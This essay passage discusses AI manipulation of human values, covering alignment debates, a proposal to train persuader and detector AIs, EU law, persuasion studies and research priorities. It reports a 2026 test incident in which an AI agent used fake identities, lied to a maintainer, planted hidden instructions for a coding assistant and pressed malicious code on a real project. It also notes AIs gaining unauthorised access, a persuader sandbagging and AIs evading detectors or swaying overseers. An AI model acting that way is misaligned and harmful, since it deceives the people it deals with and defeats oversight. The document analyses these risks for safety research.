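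Christiano shared some of this concern. A community with terrible habits of thought would normally lose influence to others, but under his plan it would keep its share and might use it for something that nobody really likes. However, he saw little evidence that such decline would be widespread and permanent. He guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about 20%, with half of that loss coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Dai put the loss at well over 50%. Neither estimate came from a model, but the gap between them affects how valuable protected deliberation is. On Dai's view, Bob would probably go wrong even if he were safe from Alice. Christiano's main fear was that people would use AI to lock in a bad view, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

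Dai had proposed a different design in December 2018, meant to work even if its users' values are corrupted. The AI's final goal is defined by what a group of idealised humans would settle on after reflection. These might be detailed computer emulations of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual world where no powerful outsider could manipulate them. Running the emulations would take far too much computing power at first, so the designers give the AI a hint that it can serve its goal for now by learning from real people. If Alice corrupts Bob, the AI's final goal stays the same. Once the AI is powerful enough, it can stop relying on Bob and work out what to do directly from that goal. It could then see how far his values had moved and, in principle, help him undo the damage.

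Dai wanted this AI to assume that the people around it could become corrupt at any time, and to resist if they tried to change its final goal. He did not want it to wait for signs of trouble, such as people contradicting each other, because an attacker might corrupt everyone in the same direction.

That protects Bob from Alice, but it also stops him from correcting the AI. If the designers described the idealised humans badly, he could not fix the mistake later. Christiano mentioned two ways the idealisation might go wrong. Vladimir Slepnev had suggested that an idealised person might conclude they were probably in a simulation and behave differently, and Dai that such a person might selfishly favour themselves over the real person they were meant to represent. Another commenter at first preferred to trust real people in a situation over idealised ones reasoning about it from far away. Christiano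 answered that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and the commenter accepted this.

### Philosophical advice

With a good enough AI adviser, Bob might not need to be shielded from Alice's arguments. He could listen to them, and the adviser would tell him which were sound and which were merely persuasive. It would have to identify the assumptions in an argument, judge whether the conclusion followed, and explain any fault in a way Bob could check.

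Such an AI would be hard to train. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for moral arguments. If people rate the AI's philosophical answers, it may learn to persuade them, which is the ability Bob needs protection from. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Dai described a future in which AI advisers are extremely convincing but bad at philosophy, and people under their influence lose the ability to reason their way to the truth.

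Dai had earlier compared kinds of intellectual progress to levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to classify problems. Problems near the bottom include those where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, even if finding one is hard. Higher levels add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the question. Dai thought that several approaches to alignment would speed up the kinds of progress that resemble problems low in the hierarchy. If philosophy resembles the higher ones or lies outside the hierarchy, AI could keep producing new technology, including new ways to persuade people, faster than it helped anyone to judge them.

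It remains an open question whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Dai discussed this in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Another Forethought episode covered whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they were, and the danger that developers would select against moral reasoning whose results seemed weird to them and so lock in mediocre reasoning. An AI selected this way would be a poor guide whenever Bob needed to accept an uncomfortable argument.

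Christiano thought researchers could improve AI's relative ability at such questions. He favoured work on debate and on factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into pieces small enough to answer separately. In 2024, Lukas Finnveden argued more broadly for work on "AI for epistemics", meaning AI that helps people and institutions form accurate beliefs. Much of this work can begin with questions of fact, where researchers can compare the AI's answers with the truth. An AI that learned to reason carefully about facts might also reason carefully about values, but researchers could not confirm this by checking its answers against known correct ones.

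Some readers of Dai's work doubt that the project makes sense. One suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and that people make things up based on their starting assumptions and surroundings. Another wanted the project to aim for much less than solving every problem, and feared that people would use an unsolvable problem to justify very costly policies such as pausing AI. A limited adviser could still help Bob without a complete theory of how to do philosophy, for example by pointing out that an argument uses "important" in two different senses.

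### Hardening

Tom Davidson proposed a way for AI to find such faults systematically in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2022). The idea is to discover people's weaknesses before an attacker does, much as security engineers attack their own software in order to repair it. It has four steps:

1. In a secure environment, researchers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. The persuader may manipulate people if that works.
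2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques the persuader used, in terms that people can understand.
3. Researchers train limited "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques.
4. The persuader tries again on people who now have a detector to help them, and the cycle continues until it stops finding new techniques.

Developers would repeat this with each new generation of AI. They would use the detectors to monitor other AIs and help human overseers, but would never deploy the persuader. Other AIs in use would not have had the persuader's training, so the detectors should usually be able to detect their manipulation. Davidson also wanted to train AIs to prefer methods of persuasion that work much better for truths than for falsehoods, such as deductive reasoning.

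The proposal partly answers Dai's point that a defender has no labelled examples to learn from. The researchers know which statements are false, so they can tell when the persuader has misled someone and use these labelled cases to train the detector. People can also check a random sample of the detector's warnings.

A warning might be weak evidence, though. Davidson imagined a detector that alerts Bob to a feature three times as likely to appear in deceptive arguments as in honest ones. If one argument in a hundred is deceptive, an argument with this feature has only about a 3% chance of being deceptive. Three independent features of the same strength would raise the chance to about 21%. Bob would probably do better to check such an argument than to reject it.

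Davidson did not expect the method to work against superintelligent AI. Some techniques may be impossible for people to understand, and others may work only in the situation where an AI uses them. A persuader that understood the purpose of the research might perform badly on purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a detector reading one text at a time would miss an AI that undermined a group by never saying anything good about it. Researchers could look for this by comparing what the AI writes about different groups across many conversations.

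The method also depends on statements with known answers. Researchers have these for history and computer code, but not for how Bob should live. Tricks such as false urgency may look the same in factual and moral arguments, so a detector could warn him about those. It would help little against a moral argument that used none of the tricks it was trained to detect.

The research could also help attackers. The first step requires building the AI that Alice would most like to own. Davidson proposed keeping it in a secure environment, and acknowledged that the work could do harm if powerful techniques leaked before the defences were ready. The detector is also a risk, because if Alice had a copy, her AI could rewrite each message until it got past the detector. Davidson thought the approach might bring fairly large benefits or very little, and that experiments were the only way to find out.

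### Agreements and law

An agreement or a law could give a would-be manipulator a reason not to try, whereas other defences make the target harder to manipulate. Christiano suggested that people could promise not to use certain kinds of manipulation or race ahead of each other, and that whole societies could adopt such norms. He thought people might want to make these agreements fairly early if they began to suspect that someone was manipulating the social contract for their own gain.

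Any rule against manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, a way to detect it and a penalty. Christiano noted that limits on persuasion hurt people who have a lot of money for advertising or whose views sound best in a shouting match, and that these people may use those advantages to block the limits. Dai replied that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, but in 2021 he thought almost nobody was.

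Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

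The ban would probably cover Alice's campaign if her AI used false names to talk Bob out of his savings. It wouldn't matter whether she meant to distort his judgement, since the effect is enough. The ban therefore avoids the philosophical dispute about whether a sincere person can manipulate someone.

But the law covers decisions and harm, whereas Bob's problem is a change in what he cares about. If his values shift gradually over two years, there may be no single decision to point to, and by then he may deny that he was harmed. A campaign of accurate but carefully selected facts may not count as deceptive. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out some of the organisations with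 the most reason to influence a foreign population. And a regulator has to find out about a campaign before it can punish anyone, so the law depends on the same detection that is difficult for Bob's AI.

### Trials of protective measures

Lawmakers often favour labelling messages that come from an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels make such messages less persuasive. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far participants changed their minds or how accurate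 they thought the message was. A label may still be useful for other reasons, but it gives readers no information about whether the argument is any good.

A warning that the AI is biased tells people more, but it may not help either. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social and political questions. Some had an AI assistant whose suggested words favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not reverse it. This is discouraging for any screening system that lets a message through with a note attached.

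Inoculation teaches people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, usually by showing them a weak or harmless example. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports six controlled experiments with 6,464 participants, in which short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies improved people's ability to recognise them. In a further test of 22,632 YouTube users, those who had seen one of the videos as an advertisement were on average about 5% better at naming the technique in an example. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which text and video lessons could remain effective for a month and reminders helped keep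 them from fading.

These results partly support the hardening proposal, since they show that people can learn to recognise techniques once someone has described them. But the participants saw fixed examples of known tricks. An AI that adapts to Bob could avoid the tricks he has learned and instead present him with a large number of facts, which a lesson on scapegoating would not help him resist.

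Limiting the length and pace of messages is a defence that doesn't require anyone to recognise manipulation. Such limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. Bob's AI could impose similar limits on everyone who writes to him, perhaps by shortening long messages and delivering them once a day. An AI under these limits would still be about as persuasive as an expert human, so they would weaken Alice's campaign without stopping it.

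An assistant that answers an argument seems to help more than a notice attached to the argument. In the debate studies, for example, people judged facts more accurately after hearing both sides. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and an AI replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

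This is fairly good evidence that an AI can help people repair false beliefs, at least when they are willing to talk to it. It is much less clear whether an AI could repair values, because the AI in the study could appeal to facts that contradicted the theory. There is also little evidence about protection from influence that continues for months. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* doubts that an AI could easily and reliably manipulate people, and expects other defences against AI to be a better use of effort. It still calls for more research on long-term influence from AI companions, and on which protections work against a single attempt at manipulation and which work against manipulation within a lasting relationship. Bob would need the latter if Alice's AI had become his friend.

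## Whether the problem arises later than badly motivated AI

How soon Bob needs these defences depends on when an AI could run a campaign like Alice's. In the 2018 exchange, Shah originally ranked manipulation as less urgent because it seemed "like a further-away problem". He expected trouble from badly motivated AI to come first. He could be right about that order even if people ought to start work on manipulation now.

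### What has to happen first

Manipulation by AI becomes a serious threat to people's values in general when four conditions hold at once:

- AIs are persuasive enough to change what people value.
- Those AIs are in regular contact with a large number of people.
- Someone has a reason to use them for this. It could be a person like Alice, or an unaligned AI with aims of its own.
- The AIs and institutions that might protect people lag behind.

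The conditions about contact and motive seem to hold already. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and advertisers, political campaigns and governments were trying to change people's minds long before they had AI.

It is less certain whether defenders will lag. In 2018 Christiano sketched what a good case for worrying about changing values might look like, which included a chance of perhaps 50% that AI would speed up harmful kinds of change far more than the understanding of how to prevent them. People might then go through several generations' worth of change before they understood much more about prevention than they already did. The lag may be worst at the beginning. Shah thought, and Dai agreed, that sufficiently narrow AI systems had essentially no hope of avoiding accidentally corrupting their users' values, whatever safety techniques people developed. A narrow AI would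 presumably be no better at protecting users from deliberate manipulation, though it might be quite good at manipulating them.

The condition about persuasiveness is the hardest to judge, partly because it is unclear how persuasive an AI would need to be. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that, without countermeasures, a powerful AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy. For example, it might present someone with evidence that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them and should not be trusted. The essay does not claim that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and its author doubts that an AI would need to. Turning Bob against one friend is a much smaller change than giving him new values, but an AI could make many such changes over time.

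Existing AIs sometimes pursue aims that their users would reject, but people can usually switch them off or retrain them. Badly motivated AI could cause a catastrophe only if it were capable enough to prevent this. A fair test of whether manipulation arises later would compare early cases of both problems, and then catastrophic cases of both. It would be unfair to compare today's minor failures of motivation with a future in which AI has changed the values of whole countries.

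### How Shah's reason changed

In response to Shah's claim, Dai asked, "Why is that a further-away problem?" Shah replied that, looking back, he did not like that reason. He said he had an intuition that the problem wasn't urgent and wanted to quickly write that down, but the sentence came out wrong.

He still kept the intuition. Later in the thread, while defending a different argument, he explained that he had started with an intuition and then looked for the reasons behind it. He would not be surprised if someone could show in half an hour that his reasons were wrong, but he would be a little surprised if they could show that the intuition was wrong. This makes the exchange weak support for the original claim, especially as nobody in it worked out an argument that manipulation would come later.

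Shah replaced the reason he had dropped with the argument from competitiveness and the hope that a world run mostly by aligned AIs would leave little opportunity for manipulation. He wasn't sure whether a single unaligned AI could still manipulate everyone in that world, and he said he was confused about the topic and would need to think about it more.

### Manipulation in a mostly aligned world

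The opportunity for manipulation in such a world depends on which AIs count as possible manipulators. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 AIs are aligned with their users and 10 are not, and that 5% of users would like to change other people's values for their own benefit. Then the 10 unaligned AIs might manipulate people, and so might about 50 aligned AIs whose users would ask them to. Those 50 would remain possible manipulators even if researchers aligned the other 10.

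The numbers are invented, but they show why Dai replied with the case of Alice and Bob. Shah's argument works well for unaligned manipulators, but increasing the proportion of aligned AIs does nothing to stop aligned ones from manipulating people.

Other AIs are also less likely to intervene in Alice's case. Almost everyone has a reason to stop an unaligned AI that is manipulating people. But Alice has rights and perhaps allies, and her AI may be doing nothing illegal. Another person's AI that discovered her campaign would act against it only if its user wanted it to, and many users might not care what happened to Bob.

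Shah preferred to deal with people like Alice by means other than technical AI research. He suggested convincing everyone to be cautious, or else gaining a decisive advantage and enforcing caution. He pointed out that a technology that made humans smarter would raise all the same problems, and thought it would be easiest to address them at that level. He may be right about the remedy, but if the problem comes from what people want to do to one another, it can arise as soon as they have a good enough tool, even before any AI has bad motives.

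The argument also describes a world in which people have already solved the motivation problem and put aligned AIs in charge of most things. Even if manipulation would be rare in that world, we can infer little from this about how common it would be before then.

### The case for an early arrival

The simplest reason manipulation could become a problem before badly motivated AI does is that an AI can manipulate people while doing what its user wants. Suppose Alice tells her AI to win Bob over. An AI that caused a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims would have to be capable enough to act against the people trying to control it, whereas Alice's AI has her help. She can pay for its computing power, give it Bob's details and choose a new approach when one fails.

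When Christiano described asymmetric persuasion in 2019, he noted that it could be relevant before AI becomes powerful. An AI might become very good at persuasion while it is still unable to run a company or do original science. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small model with the right training became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Alice might therefore not need the most advanced AI of her time, or permission from the company that makes it.

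Alice might not need an AI that is more persuasive than people. A human recruiter can work on only a few people at once, but Alice can run as many copies of her AI as she can afford. Even if each copy were only as good as an ordinary recruiter, the campaign could reach far more people than any movement has recruiters for. How soon this matters depends on how clever the AI is, how much it costs to run, and who controls the channels that reach people.

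Christiano thought in 2018 that important versions of these problems existed with or without AI, and that AI would make them critical sooner. It was not obvious to him that AI would also bring the solutions sooner. On this view, people already change one another's values in ways that nobody would endorse, so it is more useful to ask when AI will make this much worse than to ask when the problem will arrive.

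Dai at first concentrated on attacks that use philosophical arguments, but he later noticed that people also change greatly when they fall in love. He expected that developers could easily use reinforcement learning to train AIs, or characters played by AIs, to make people fall in love with them. He asked how anyone would train an AI to defend against this, and whether most people would want the defence. This kind of attack could come early, because an AI companion does not have to win any arguments. Bob might adopt its opinions because he cared about it.

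There are also good reasons to expect the problem to arise later. Most of the effects researchers have measured faded within months, and it is hard to hold anyone's attention for years. People may also become more suspicious as they get used to persuasive AI. Manipulation could still become serious before badly motivated AI does, but showing that it will would require evidence that AIs can already change people's values or will soon be able to.

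### Opinions, deception and values

People who disagree about whether AI manipulation has already happened may have different events in mind. An AI might shift someone's opinion on an issue, deceive someone to complete a task, or change the values of many people for a long time. An AI could become capable of one of these things years before another.

Researchers have observed shifts of opinion many times, most thoroughly in the persuasion trials.

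Deception during a task gets someone to do one particular thing, such as open a file or approve a payment. It only has to work briefly and can leave the victim's values unchanged. AI agents have attempted this against real people, most clearly in July 2026.

Nobody has shown that AI has lastingly changed people's values on a large scale. The closest controlled evidence is the study by Teng and colleagues, in which participants' judgements of particular acts stayed changed for two weeks. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further, treating "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing AIs can "hack" some people. The term loosely describes people who lose touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. The essay says they act in the interest of the AI, or of a character it plays, in ways that conflict with their earlier behaviour. It acknowledges that most adults are hard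 to convert because they already hold competing ideas, but warns that an AI could target children instead.

These cases are weak evidence of the threat to Bob. A person in this state may already have been ill or close to it, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. The cases also don't show that anyone can steer a person towards chosen values, as Alice wants to do. But they do suggest that trials of a single short conversation may miss what happens to a small number of people who talk to an AI for weeks.

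The lack of an observed case is only modestly reassuring, because a large change in values would be hard to recognise. If most people in a country used similar assistants and slowly came to care about different things, researchers would have few unaffected people to compare them with. Values also change over a decade for many other reasons. A shift of opinion in an experiment or a false identity on a website is much easier to document, so we would expect to see evidence of those first, even if subtler changes were already under way.

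### The software maintainer

The case of July 2026 came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The institute had asked AI agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated computer network. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking misuse so that it could measure the agents' full abilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines.

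AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent chose the project because the developer's email address used a domain it had already come across in the test environment. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the simulated network.

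The agent could not insert the code without approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It researched the people who ran the project and created fake identities to press for approval. A 24-year-old student examined the proposed change and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent then altered the code, claimed that the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It also joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found it helpful.

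The student did not realise he was arguing with an AI. He later told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusions after reading the replies from both accounts. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, with help from Claude, another of Anthropic's AIs. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that the agents caused any real-world harm.

Some of this resembles the campaign against Bob. The agent used several names, created a false impression of agreement, changed its story when someone objected, and made a person who was right less sure of himself. It also tried to mislead the developer's AI coding assistant by leaving it hidden instructions. But the agent was trying to get the maintainer to approve one piece of code, and had no reason to change what he cared about. The student could also find out who was right by running the program,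 whereas Bob has no comparable way to test whether he should give his life to Alice's movement.

AISI said that this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also urged caution, because the events were few and the conditions unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, though agents behaved the same way in other runs. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than a simulation.

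Later analysis weakened confusion as an excuse. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how alignment failures had contributed. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 had continued such attacks even after the institute repeatedly told it that its targets were real people unconnected to the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm and went ahead. Its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated, which served to justify its actions.

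Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to Kumari, Anthropic also restarted the model from a point in the record of the main incident, and it began the attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this from the start. Still, the difference between models suggests that the behaviour depends on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is.

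### How institutions class the risk

AI companies and regulators have reached different conclusions about whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks they check the most capable models for.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which the company considers stronger safeguards necessary. A model would cross the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale. The company added the threshold to put into practice its own research on how generative AI can manipulate people. It classed the threshold under misuse, which fits the case of Alice, whose AI obeys her. The threshold covers beliefs and behaviour but does not treat lasting changes in values separately.

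OpenAI had moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion had been on the list since 2023. OpenAI said it did not meet the revised framework's criteria, which require a risk of severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

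OpenAI based this decision on the kind of harm persuasion causes, so it is not evidence that manipulation is far away. A gradual change in values fits OpenAI's criteria badly whenever it happens. It might well be impossible to remedy, since Bob may no longer want the remedy, but it would cause no deaths and the harm would be hard to measure in money.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters were concerned that someone could use a model to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do, and so undermine democratic processes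 and fundamental rights. Companies that follow the code have to consider manipulation and loss of control at the same time, regardless of which they expect to become serious first.

### Failures of control in the same year

Badly motivated AI has also already appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and SC Media mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and partly to biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet.

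Early cases of both problems therefore appeared in the same period, which counts against Shah's original claim but doesn't show that manipulation comes first. Deliberate and lasting changes to people's values may still be further off, but so may an AI that nobody can correct, and the incidents of 2026 don't show which is closer. The two problems may also arrive together. The easiest way for an AI to avoid correction might be to persuade its overseers, and anyone who could direct an equally persuasive AI could use it on Bob.

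## Which problem should be worked on first

Which problem to work on first depends on how long each defence takes to build, as well as on which problem will arrive first. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that badly motivated AI becomes dangerous in 10 years and preventing it takes 4 years of work, while manipulation becomes dangerous in 15 years and a defence against it takes 14. Work on manipulation would have to start within a year, even though that danger arrives five years later, while work on motivation could wait six years.

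Early work can also show how hard a problem is. In the 2018 exchange, Dai told Shah that even if manipulation was further away (a reason Shah had given and then withdrew), people should study it now, if only to produce persuasive evidence in case the problem turned out to be very hard. If no AI could protect Bob from Alice's AI, delaying advanced AI would look much more attractive, and governments would need to learn this while they could still delay it.

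These are reasons to start some work soon, but they don't show that manipulation deserves more effort than motivation does. Showing that would require comparing what an extra year of work would achieve on each problem. Christiano and Dai both made rough attempts at this comparison.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano wrote that his reason for considering alignment more urgent was "entirely quantitative" and depended heavily on uncertain facts. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years at more than one in three. Subjective years seem to measure how much thought and change takes place, which could run ahead of the calendar once AI speeds things up. If superhuman AI did arrive in that time, he guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the total value of the future. The expected loss is therefore

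1/3 × 20% ≈ 6.7%, or about 0.33% for each of the 20 years.

Christiano put it at 0.3% a year and thought the problem looked reasonably tractable. He guessed that trying to influence how society's values change in other ways was perhaps ten times less cost-effective.

That comparison covers much more than Alice's campaign. Christiano was thinking of every process that might change values in ways people would not endorse, including new technology and the pressure to stay economically or militarily competitive. He gave no separate figure for manipulation.

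Dai at first took the factor of ten to mean that corrupted values would reduce the future's value by 2%, a tenth of the 20% loss from misalignment. Christiano explained that he had meant cost-effectiveness, not the total value at risk. Cost-effectiveness depends on both how much value is at risk and how much of the loss a year of work would prevent. Corrupted values could therefore threaten as much value as misalignment and still be a tenth as cost-effective to work on, if a year of work prevented a tenth as much of the loss.

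In his sketch of a case for worrying about value change, Christiano gave a 50% chance that AI would speed up harmful change more than the understanding of it. He also suggested that one generation of change might halve the value of the future if people would not endorse that change. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 25% of the future's value from one generation of change.

But research could save this value only if human values are so sensitive to their surroundings, if better understanding would prevent much of the change, and if people could reach that understanding in time. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of being true, the 25% falls to about 18%. At 50% each, it falls to about 3%. Christiano gave no numbers for these steps, so someone could accept all of his figures and still get either answer.

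He had two main doubts about the case. He thought that people who cared about the issue already had a reasonable idea of how to protect themselves once alignment was solved: they could let AIs compete on their behalf while they reflected at their own pace. He also thought that most people don't care how their values change, and that this was a bigger obstacle than lack of understanding. If most people don't care, just as much value is at risk, but research can do less to protect it.

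Dai drew nearly the opposite conclusion from people's indifference. If Bob cares only a little about protecting his values, he will accept a defence only if it burdens him very little, so reducing that burden becomes very important. Dai thought it would be much easier to convince a small number of AI designers to build such protection than to convince every user to want it. Christiano agreed that a better understanding could help people who cared a little, but still thought that indifference lowered the returns to research. For manipulation in particular, Dai's point seems stronger, since a defence can protect people who never asked for it, as spam filters do.

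### Dai's figures and the number of researchers

Dai thought the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could be worth. He put each risk above 20%, assuming superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years.

Dai's figures were chances of catastrophe, whereas Christiano's 20% was a share of value, but they are roughly comparable if a catastrophe destroys nearly all value. Combined with Christiano's one-in-three chance of superhuman AI, Dai's figures imply a loss of more than 0.33% a year from each problem. His estimate for corruption includes accidents and leaves out manipulation by unaligned AI, so it doesn't isolate deliberate manipulation either.

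The chance of superhuman AI has little effect on the comparison between the problems, because it raises or lowers both losses together. Dai and Christiano also gave similar figures for the loss from bad motivation. They disagree almost entirely about how much value is at risk from corrupted values and how far research could help. Christiano asked Dai for a positive argument that the risk was so large. Dai replied that they had discussed his arguments before without coming close to agreeing, and that he thought it was fine for people to disagree about such things.

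He had another argument that did not require them to agree. By his count, about 20 researchers were working full time, mostly on AI motivation, and as far as he knew nobody was working on value corruption. An extra person usually achieves more on a problem that nobody has studied, because the easiest discoveries are still available, and might also help a new field grow. So even if the risk from value corruption was ten times smaller, the next researcher might do more good by working on it.

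Dai suggested a rule of thumb that the number of people working on a risk should be roughly proportional to its size. If 20 people work on motivation, a risk one tenth as large should have at least two. Christiano thought this was roughly right, though he might put two to ten times more resources per unit of risk into problems that were easier to make progress on. He was happy to recommend that about ten times as many people work on motivation as on value change. He added that he could call motivation more urgent and still think value change might be a better investment at present.

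A simple model shows how they could come so close. Suppose the benefit of adding a researcher to a problem equals the problem's importance divided by the number of people working on it, including the new one. Importance here combines the value at risk with how much research can help. The table shows the benefit of adding a researcher to value corruption, as a multiple of the benefit of adding a 21st researcher to motivation.

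| Importance of value corruption compared with motivation | Nobody works on it yet | 2 people already do | 20 people already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| One tenth | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| One hundredth | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

If value corruption is a tenth as important as motivation, the first researcher to work on it does about twice as much good as they would by working on motivation, but a third would do more good on motivation. If the two problems are equally important, the value corruption field should grow to about 20 people. On almost any plausible estimate, then, value corruption is neglected enough to justify a few researchers, but the case for a large field depends on whether Dai is right about its importance.

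The model may be unfair to Christiano. If his factor of ten already accounted for nobody working on the problem, the model counts neglect twice, and even the first researcher should choose motivation. He accepted the staffing rule, which suggests that he did not mean the factor that way, but he never said exactly what it included.

The researcher counts are also from 2018. Many people have since studied how well AI can persuade, so the column for a field with no researchers no longer describes research on manipulation as a whole. It may still roughly describe research on lasting changes in values, which very few of the trials measured.

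### What can wait

Someone could accept these estimates and still want to postpone the work. In Christiano's division of the problem, working out how people should deliberate seemed relatively easy to postpone, since nobody needs the answer until they start deliberating. Helping people avoid errors in deliberation might be more urgent. Bob doesn't need a theory of moral reasoning this year, but if Alice's AI leads him into a serious error, he may later use any such theory to defend his new beliefs.

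Shah made a similar argument about metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works. If the people in charge of AI agreed that metaphilosophy was hard and needed solving, he expected them to make progress given enough time and a well-motivated AI to help. If they did not agree, he was very pessimistic about the AI doing the work anyway. He therefore saw this mostly as a problem of social coordination, and supported more public writing about what people should do once they have advanced AI.

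This plan is sensible so long as the people in charge can still recognise a good argument for caution, but manipulation could take away that ability. Alice would gain a lot by convincing them that they already knew what was right and had no reason to wait, so protecting their judgement can't be one of the tasks they put off.

### Coordination instead of research

Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to solve the problems Dai had raised, mostly through measures aimed at humans rather than through the design of AI. Dai asked why the same optimism did not also make the motivation problem less urgent, since people who could coordinate that well could stop or delay AI until researchers had taken the time they needed to solve it.

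Shah gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, delaying AI meant interfering with something already under way, whereas norms for how people should use AI were not yet established. He expected the public to be especially cautious about new things. Second, he thought people found it easier to commit to giving something up later than to give it up today. For example, a society might readily agree to delay space colonisation if automation was about to give everyone a life of leisure.

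Dai asked whether these reasons would also have applied to AI itself when it was new. At that time, a rule against developing it would also have bound only people's future selves. If the argument was sound, people should have expected to coordinate then, and their failure was just bad luck. He also asked Shah to name a realistic global agreement that would prevent both accidental corruption and deliberate manipulation.

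The European Union's ban on some manipulative uses of AI gives Shah's view some support, since lawmakers restricted those uses while companies kept developing the technology. But the ban is regional and has gaps, so it is far from the global agreement that Dai asked for.

Shah also doubted that technical work could help. He argued that if a safeguard does what its operator would want on reflection, a well-motivated AI would provide it anyway, and if it does something the operator would not want, the operator has no reason to use it.

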